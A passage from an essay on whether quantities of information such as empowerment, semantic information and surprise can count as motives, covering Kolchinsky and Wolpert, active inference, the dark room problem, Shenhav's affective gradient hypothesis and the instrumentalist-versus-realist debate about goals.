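Each drive favours a different room, but an agent that values only variety in its actions, as in some versions of the maximum occupancy principle, would have no preference because every room has four buttons. Choices over time would also test the drives, since an information seeker should lose interest in the coin after a few dozen tosses, while a surprise seeker should keep returning to the random pictures. The map would have to be so detailed that people learned nothing new by visiting a place, which may be hard to achieve.

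The experimenter could then charge a small fee for each person's favourite room and raise it until they chose another. The fee at which they switched would measure how much the drive matters to them compared with money. Recording many choices per person would show whether individuals mix drives or differ from one another. A second group could play without any explanation of the buttons. If only the informed group favoured the room with control, the result would support the view that people seek empowerment when they can foresee it and otherwise seek novelty.

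## Does a quantity of information amount to a motive?

Suppose people in the four-room experiment always paid for the room where each button showed a different picture. Empowerment would then predict their choices, but they might not want empowerment for its own sake. They might enjoy watching a button work, or have learned that control is usually useful. To count an amount of information as a motive, we would need to know what the information is about and what it does inside the agent, neither of which Shannon designed his theory to address.

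Claude Shannon wrote in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that messages often have meaning, but that it is irrelevant to the engineering problem of transmitting them. For an engineer, it matters only that the sender selected one message from a set. The mathematician Warren Weaver added, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, that a meaningful message and pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information. A telegram that will report either a birth or a death, with equal probability, carries 1 bit, and so does a coin toss. So the lamp and the cheese could each score 1 bit while the mouse was learning to follow the lamp, though the mouse presumably cared only about the cheese.

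### Information that helps an agent survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed a way to identify the information that matters to the agent that has it. They defined **semantic information** as the information about its environment that a system needs to continue existing. They chose survival over a utility function because information that serves a goal chosen by a scientist has meaning for the scientist and not necessarily for the agent. They also rejected an approach based on evolutionary history, in which a small black spot means "fly" to a frog because snapping at such spots fed its ancestors. That approach doesn't cover anything that never evolved.

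Their method resembles an experiment. They measure how well a system persists over some period, then scramble what it knows about its surroundings and measure again. The measure of persistence, or **viability**, is the negative entropy of the system's state at the end of the period. A living body is one of very few possible arrangements of its matter, so an animal that stays alive keeps its entropy low. The value of the information is the loss of viability that scrambling causes:

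$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}$$

Swapping rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many crumble within a year, and moving hurricanes to other warm seas makes little difference to their state an hour later. But birds that have hidden food for the winter will often starve if someone moves them to an unfamiliar forest, so their memories of where the food is have a high value.

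To find the amount of semantic information, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble as much as they can without changing viability, and count what is left:

$$\mathcal{S} = \min_{\phi}\, I_{\phi}(X;Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\phi} = V_{\text{actual}}$$

Here $X$ is the system, $Y$ is its environment and $\phi$ is a way of blurring the differences between states of the environment. A bird that remembers which of eight trees holds its food has 3 bits of information. If it can smell the food from the neighbouring tree, it needs to know only the right pair of trees, so 2 of the 3 bits are semantic. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's own example, a system has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings, but only the 1 bit that gives the food's location affects its survival.

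*Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applied the definition to simulated foragers. According to *The Physics of Life* (2025), adding noise to a forager's senses has no effect on its survival up to a threshold, beyond which survival falls steadily. Some of what the forager senses therefore doesn't help it survive.

The definition handles the lamp example well. If the mouse lives on cheese and the lamp shows where the cheese is, scrambling the signal would leave the mouse hungrier. Once the experimenter breaks the link between the lamp and the cheese, scrambling the signal no longer affects the mouse's hunger. The 1 bit of information between lamp and mouse is then meaningless, although the mouse still follows the lamp.

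But the number of semantic bits is a poor guide to how much they matter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger containing a million joules of energy in one of two places, and a system that has time to visit only one. Knowing the place gains the system half a million joules on average, while acquiring that bit takes a minimum of about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. If the hamburger were a crumb with a thousand joules, the same bit would gain the system only 500. As with Berlyne's measure of conflict, the bits have to be combined with a separate measure of what is at stake. The number of bits also includes harmful information, such as that of a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it, and only the sign of $\Delta V$ shows that this information is harmful.

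Measuring survival also leaves out many motives. A well-fed mouse that runs to cheese for the taste has no semantic information about it, because missing the cheese would not shorten its life. Knowing where to buy cigarettes makes no difference to a smoker's survival over an hour and may reduce it over fifty years, but neither effect measures how much she wants them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist still chooses the viability function, but reply that it applies to any physical system, that staying in existence is necessary for almost every other goal, and that it may be possible to derive the function objectively. This is a good reason to study survival, but an agent's need to stay alive to reach a goal doesn't show how much it wants that goal.

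### Beliefs, desires and direction of fit

Philosophers usually explain an action by a belief and a desire together. The mouse goes left because it wants cheese and believes there is some on the left. Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call **direction of fit**. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to match a desire. In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. The two lists might be identical, but if they say butter and the man has bought margarine, the shopper bought the wrong thing, whereas the detective recorded the purchase incorrectly. A desire is like the shopper's list, and a belief is like the detective's.

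Probabilities alone do not have a direction of fit. Suppose a mouse carries a probability of 0.8 for finding cheese, but actually finds it 60% of the time. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.15 bits. The mouse should lower the 0.8 to 0.6 if it is a belief, but find cheese more often if it is a desire. Either change can bring the divergence to zero, so the formula does not determine which one the mouse should make.

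This matters for active inference, where the distribution that expresses an agent's preferences has the form of a belief, but the agent acts to make it true. Defenders of the theory can reply that it still includes desires, because the agent wants the outcomes to which this distribution assigns high probability, and the difference in log probability between two outcomes measures how much more it wants one than the other.

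On that reading, expected free energy specifies how agents trade what they want against what they could learn. For a mouse whose preferences give cheese a probability of 0.8, cheese is better than no cheese by $\log_2(0.8/0.2) = 2$ bits. The mouse should therefore accept a room where cheese is up to 14 percentage points less likely if it expects to gain 0.28 bits of information there. A mouse whose preferences give cheese a probability of 0.99 should accept a drop of only about 4 points. An experimenter could test this, but an ordinary utility function with a bonus for information gain would make the same predictions, so a successful test would support the trade-off without showing that desires are a kind of prediction. The theory also takes the 0.8 as given, so it doesn't explain why the mouse wants cheese.

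### The dark room

The best-known objection to these theories is the **dark room problem**. An agent that simply minimises surprise should find a dark, silent room that never changes and stay there, which few animals do. In that room, it soon predicts everything perfectly and its surprise falls to 0 bits. In a room where one of eight pictures appears at random, its surprise averages at least 3 bits. *The Problems with Prediction* treats this objection as a cluster of related concerns rather than a single argument.

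Free energy theorists reply that surprise depends on what kind of creature the agent is. A mouse expects to be fed, so hunger surprises it. If its preferences assign a probability of 0.8 to finding cheese, a dark room without cheese produces 2.32 bits of surprise on every visit. The familiar room, where it finds cheese 60% of the time, produces an average of 1.12 bits, so the mouse will leave the dark room.

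Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a version that this reply doesn't cover, in which the dark room contains all the food, water and shelter the agent needs. If the mouse always finds cheese there, the room has an expected free energy of only 0.32 bits. An unexplored room has 1.04 bits, even after subtracting what the mouse expects to learn, so the mouse stays in the dark. A modeller can make it leave by adding a preference for varied surroundings, which real mice may well have. But then that preference explains why the mouse leaves, and someone who started from beliefs and desires would have given the same explanation.

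The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the problem in 2020, and Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied that year in *Controlled optimism*. An optimistic agent, which predicts that it will do well and then acts to make the prediction true, would avoid the dark room. But we would still need to know why the agent predicts food and company instead of darkness, and why it acts on this prediction when the evidence is against it. An ordinary belief would change to fit the evidence, so the optimistic prediction has the direction of fit of a desire.

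In *What do predictive coders want?*, the philosopher Colin Klein considers the problem serious. His main target is predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on only the errors. He argues that the theory's possible solutions either conflict with the evidence or require impossibly large computations. The free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real creatures. He is more hopeful about the creatures themselves, because their motivational states could take many forms consistent with the principle, including some that involve the body and its surroundings.

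Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, adds an argument about speed. Predictive processing has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals", so errors alone have to guide behavior. If an error signal contains little information, correcting a mistake takes many attempts. Klein compares this to feeding a toddler who only says no. If the toddler wants one of eight foods, a parent who offers them one at a time will need 4.5 attempts on average, whereas naming the food would take one 3-bit message. An error signal detailed enough to correct the parent immediately would contain as much information as the name. Klein accepts that correcting errors works well for some tasks, such as controlling movements. But an animal with a lion approaching doesn't have time for many attempts, which is a reason to expect that brains have a more direct way to represent what matters.

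### Raising a quantity without aiming at it

A mouse that eats regularly lives longer than one that doesn't, so it follows a greater variety of paths and leaves more droppings. The mouse's behavior increases both quantities, but that doesn't make either of them its aim.

The AI researchers Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell argued about this distinction in an online exchange on whether empowerment explains human motives. Byrnes listed three reasons why people might do something that increases their empowerment. They may have an innate drive to do it, as with breathing. They may have learned from experience that it leads to good results, as with checking the weather forecast. Or they may have reasoned that it does, or heard so from others, as when someone who has never been to prison avoids it. Cannell accepted that all three occur but thought that a general drive for empowerment and information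 accounts for much of what Byrnes attributed to separate drives, including play and the pursuit of status.

Byrnes's best evidence comes from animals that have had no chance to learn. Baby mice run from a bird-like shape overhead the first time they see one. Escaping keeps them alive and so preserves their empowerment, but they cannot have worked that out. Cannell agreed that this reaction is mostly innate.

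Byrnes argued that the benefits of play-fighting come too late for a young animal to discover by trial and error, so evolution must have supplied a drive to play. Cannell replied that estimating empowerment is useful because it stands in for distant benefits. He described a young cat and dog that had invented a chasing game. The cat often chased the dog at first, but nearly always lost when they wrestled. Being caught left the cat unable to do anything, and it learned to avoid it. Cannell thought one general drive explained this more simply than a separate drive for each such situation. But being pinned down may also hurt or frighten a cat, so the game is weak evidence for empowerment in particular.

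Byrnes also doubted that a baby could estimate its empowerment well enough to use it as a guide. Carrying a lock pick might give someone more options in a city, but on a remote mountain it is extra weight. Likewise, a newborn can't know which skills it will need later, yet newborn bats flap their arms and newborn humans don't. Cannell answered that agents estimate empowerment from what they currently know, and that a bat's long arms already make flapping a good way to affect its surroundings. He pointed out that human babies take a long time to learn to walk, as one would expect if they were discovering what their bodies can do.

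Both positions allow for some learning and some innate knowledge, so examples chosen afterwards are unlikely to decide between them. Cases where an act no longer increases empowerment would help. Byrnes mentions people who feel angry with fictional characters, over whom they have no influence. He takes this as evidence of an innate reaction, though he notes that people might instead have learned a rule too crude to exclude fiction.

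An experimenter could create such a case with a mouse that prefers a room with four exits to a room with one. Choosing between four exits gives the mouse 2 bits of empowerment. She could lock three of them and let the mouse discover this. If it still prefers the room, it probably likes something else about it, such as the space. If it loses interest, the options mattered, but perhaps only because they used to lead to food. To rule that out, she would need mice that had grown up with just as much food behind a single exit as behind four.

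### What stops the regress of goals?

A person writing a grant application could stop to answer the phone, eat a snack or go to the gym. If she keeps writing because finishing is her goal, something must have made that goal more important to her than the alternatives. If that something was another goal, we can ask what made that goal important. In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, the psychologist Amitai Shenhav calls this the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, an imaginary little person inside the head who does the thinking.

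Moreno-Bote and colleagues answer this question with a hierarchy. One permanent objective, such as keeping future paths as varied as possible, is at the top. Temporary drives, such as thirst, are below it, followed by goals, such as walking to the nearer of two wells. Thirst arises because dehydration would end all movement, and it disappears once the animal has drunk. Extrinsic rewards such as water are therefore only means to the objective. The researchers cite rats that prefer exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food, and zebrafish that keep moving even though every place is equally rewarding and prey is nearby. In a simulation, a four-legged "ant" rewarded for moving right learned only to run to the right, while one that maximised the entropy of its paths also walked, jumped and turned.

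However, any single permanent objective would stop the regress. Avoiding pain would, and so would survival, which Moreno-Bote and colleagues mention as a possibility. The argument therefore supports having one top objective but doesn't show that it is a quantity of information. The simulated ant doesn't settle this either, because its reward was unusually narrow. An ant rewarded for food, warmth and safety would probably have done more than run to the right.

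Shenhav argues that nothing chooses the goal. According to his **affective gradient hypothesis**, people constantly represent situations they might end up in and how each would feel. They move towards those that would feel better and away from those that would feel worse. The grant writer imagines the relief of submitting, the embarrassment of missing the deadline and the pleasure of lunch. She writes as long as the feelings that favour writing are stronger or more vivid. What we call her goal is a pattern in this behaviour, not its cause. The feelings need not be intense, and several can compete at once. The hypothesis does not cover habits, which Shenhav considers free of value.

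It also offers another account of curiosity, in which people may seek information for the feelings they expect from it. Checking an email, for example, removes an unpleasant uncertainty and might bring good news. The monkeys that gave up water to see a useless signal could have done so for relief from uncertainty.

Hadi (2026), in *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis*, reports a seminar at which Rosa Cao asked Shenhav why a conventional theorist couldn't just make good feelings the reward. Shenhav conceded that the two views differ little for anyone who already accepts a single measure of value. But he thought that reinforcement learning, as usually practised, requires an agent to know the value of far too many actions in advance, whereas people need to consider only the few outcomes they have in mind. He also described a study in which people listed their goals for the next day and the consequences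 of pursuing or not pursuing each one. How bad they would feel about not pursuing a goal was a better predictor of what they did than how good they would feel about pursuing it.

The hypothesis risks being able to explain any choice. If someone chooses a painful treatment, we can always suppose that refusing it would have felt worse. To test the hypothesis, researchers have to measure expected feelings separately from choices, and Shenhav suggests doing this with self-reports, bodily signals and brain imaging. The evidence so far is limited. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* found that the neural circuits that predicted people's behaviour also predicted feelings such as arousal. It describes this as consistent with theories like Shenhav's, but the researchers had designed the study around a model of reward.

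The two theories may be compatible. Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that thirst, pain and fatigue evolved as warnings that an animal is approaching a state it can't recover from. If so, feelings could move the animal at each moment, and evolution could have shaped those feelings to produce more varied paths. But the theories conflict if the variety of future paths is the animal's own aim. A gambler at the grand roulette with free meals would then play for ever, whereas on Shenhav's account he would go home when he expected to feel better there.

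### Motives that never show

A theory of motives should also allow for those that have no visible effect. Suppose cheese is worth 1 to a mouse, a shock is worth $-5$, and the mouse must either cross an electrified floor to reach the cheese or stay in an empty corner. Under the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$, it crosses on 1.8% of trials. A mouse with no interest in cheese crosses on 0.7%. Over 100 trials, they differ by about one crossing, which is too few to distinguish from chance. With the current off, the first mouse goes to the cheese 73% of the time and the second only 50%. The first mouse wanted the cheese all along, but its fear of the shock outweighed that desire.

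Other motives are dormant. Hadi reports Shenhav's example of someone listening to a talk who never considers walking out. If her phone buzzed and she considered leaving, she would immediately feel that it would be terrible. Shenhav's group calls such possibilities **affective cliffs**, and thinks they do more to keep people on course than researchers usually recognise. As long as everyone stays seated, no variable can carry information about who leaves, so the dread of embarrassment scores 0 bits. An experimenter could reveal this dread by offering the audience money to leave.

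Some motives may never have an occasion to affect behaviour. A man who would risk his life for a stranger may never meet one in danger, and he will then behave the same as a coward. A policy covers what an agent would do in every situation, so if a motive is a disposition, a complete policy would include it. But researchers only have records of situations that occurred. They can look for an outweighed or dormant motive by changing the circumstances, but only if they already suspect it exists.

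The most difficult case is a completely paralysed patient. She may be desperately thirsty, but because she has only one available action, her MEG for water is $\log 1 = 0$. We could say she would drink if she recovered, but her thirst seems real now, whether or not she ever recovers.

### Prediction or mechanism?

For an **instrumentalist**, having a goal just means that the goal predicts the agent's behaviour, as in Dennett's intentional stance. A **realist** thinks the goal must also be something inside the agent that causes the behaviour. Klein supports the realist's demand, writing that describing a phenomenon mathematically, however precisely, does not show that one has found its mechanism. He compares the study of the brain to linguistics, where several theories may pick out the same sentences as grammatical, but not all of them describe how speakers produce those sentences.

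An instrumentalist would want evidence that a goal predicts behaviour in new situations better than rival goals and simple mechanical rules do. A realist would want an intervention inside the agent, such as moving the goal on its internal map of a maze. Hunger meets the realist's standard better than any drive for information does, since injecting certain neuropeptides can make an animal hungry.

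Moreno-Bote and colleagues cite a study that might be a first step towards such evidence for an intrinsic reward. Mice exploring an open arena without rewards released dopamine at irregular moments. When a burst coincided with a movement such as rearing, the mouse became more likely to repeat that movement, and its subsequent movements became more varied. Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that dopamine may encode how surprising the mouse's next action is, which would match the reward of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ for unlikely actions. But dopamine that reinforces whatever the mouse is doing would not necessarily favour rare movements. A realist would want to know whether rarer movements come with larger bursts, and whether changing their size changes how varied the mouse's behaviour is.

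Instrumentalists and realists can often agree on an experiment. Both would move the cheese to distinguish a mouse that wants it from one that turns right out of habit. The instrumentalist would say the mice differ because they would behave differently in the new situation, while the realist would say they already differed inside and the new situation revealed the difference.

A realist and an instrumentalist about goals would still disagree about two systems that behave identically in every situation. One might be a mouse that plans its way to the cheese, and the other a machine that looks up the same moves in an enormous list. An instrumentalist has no reason to deny that the machine wants cheese, since attributing that goal to it predicts its moves equally well. A realist could point to what happens when someone interferes with each system. Making the mouse dislike cheese would change its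 moves in every maze, but altering an entry in the list would change only one move. The realist would conclude that only the mouse has a goal, while the instrumentalist could take the same result as evidence of how each system is likely to behave after damage.
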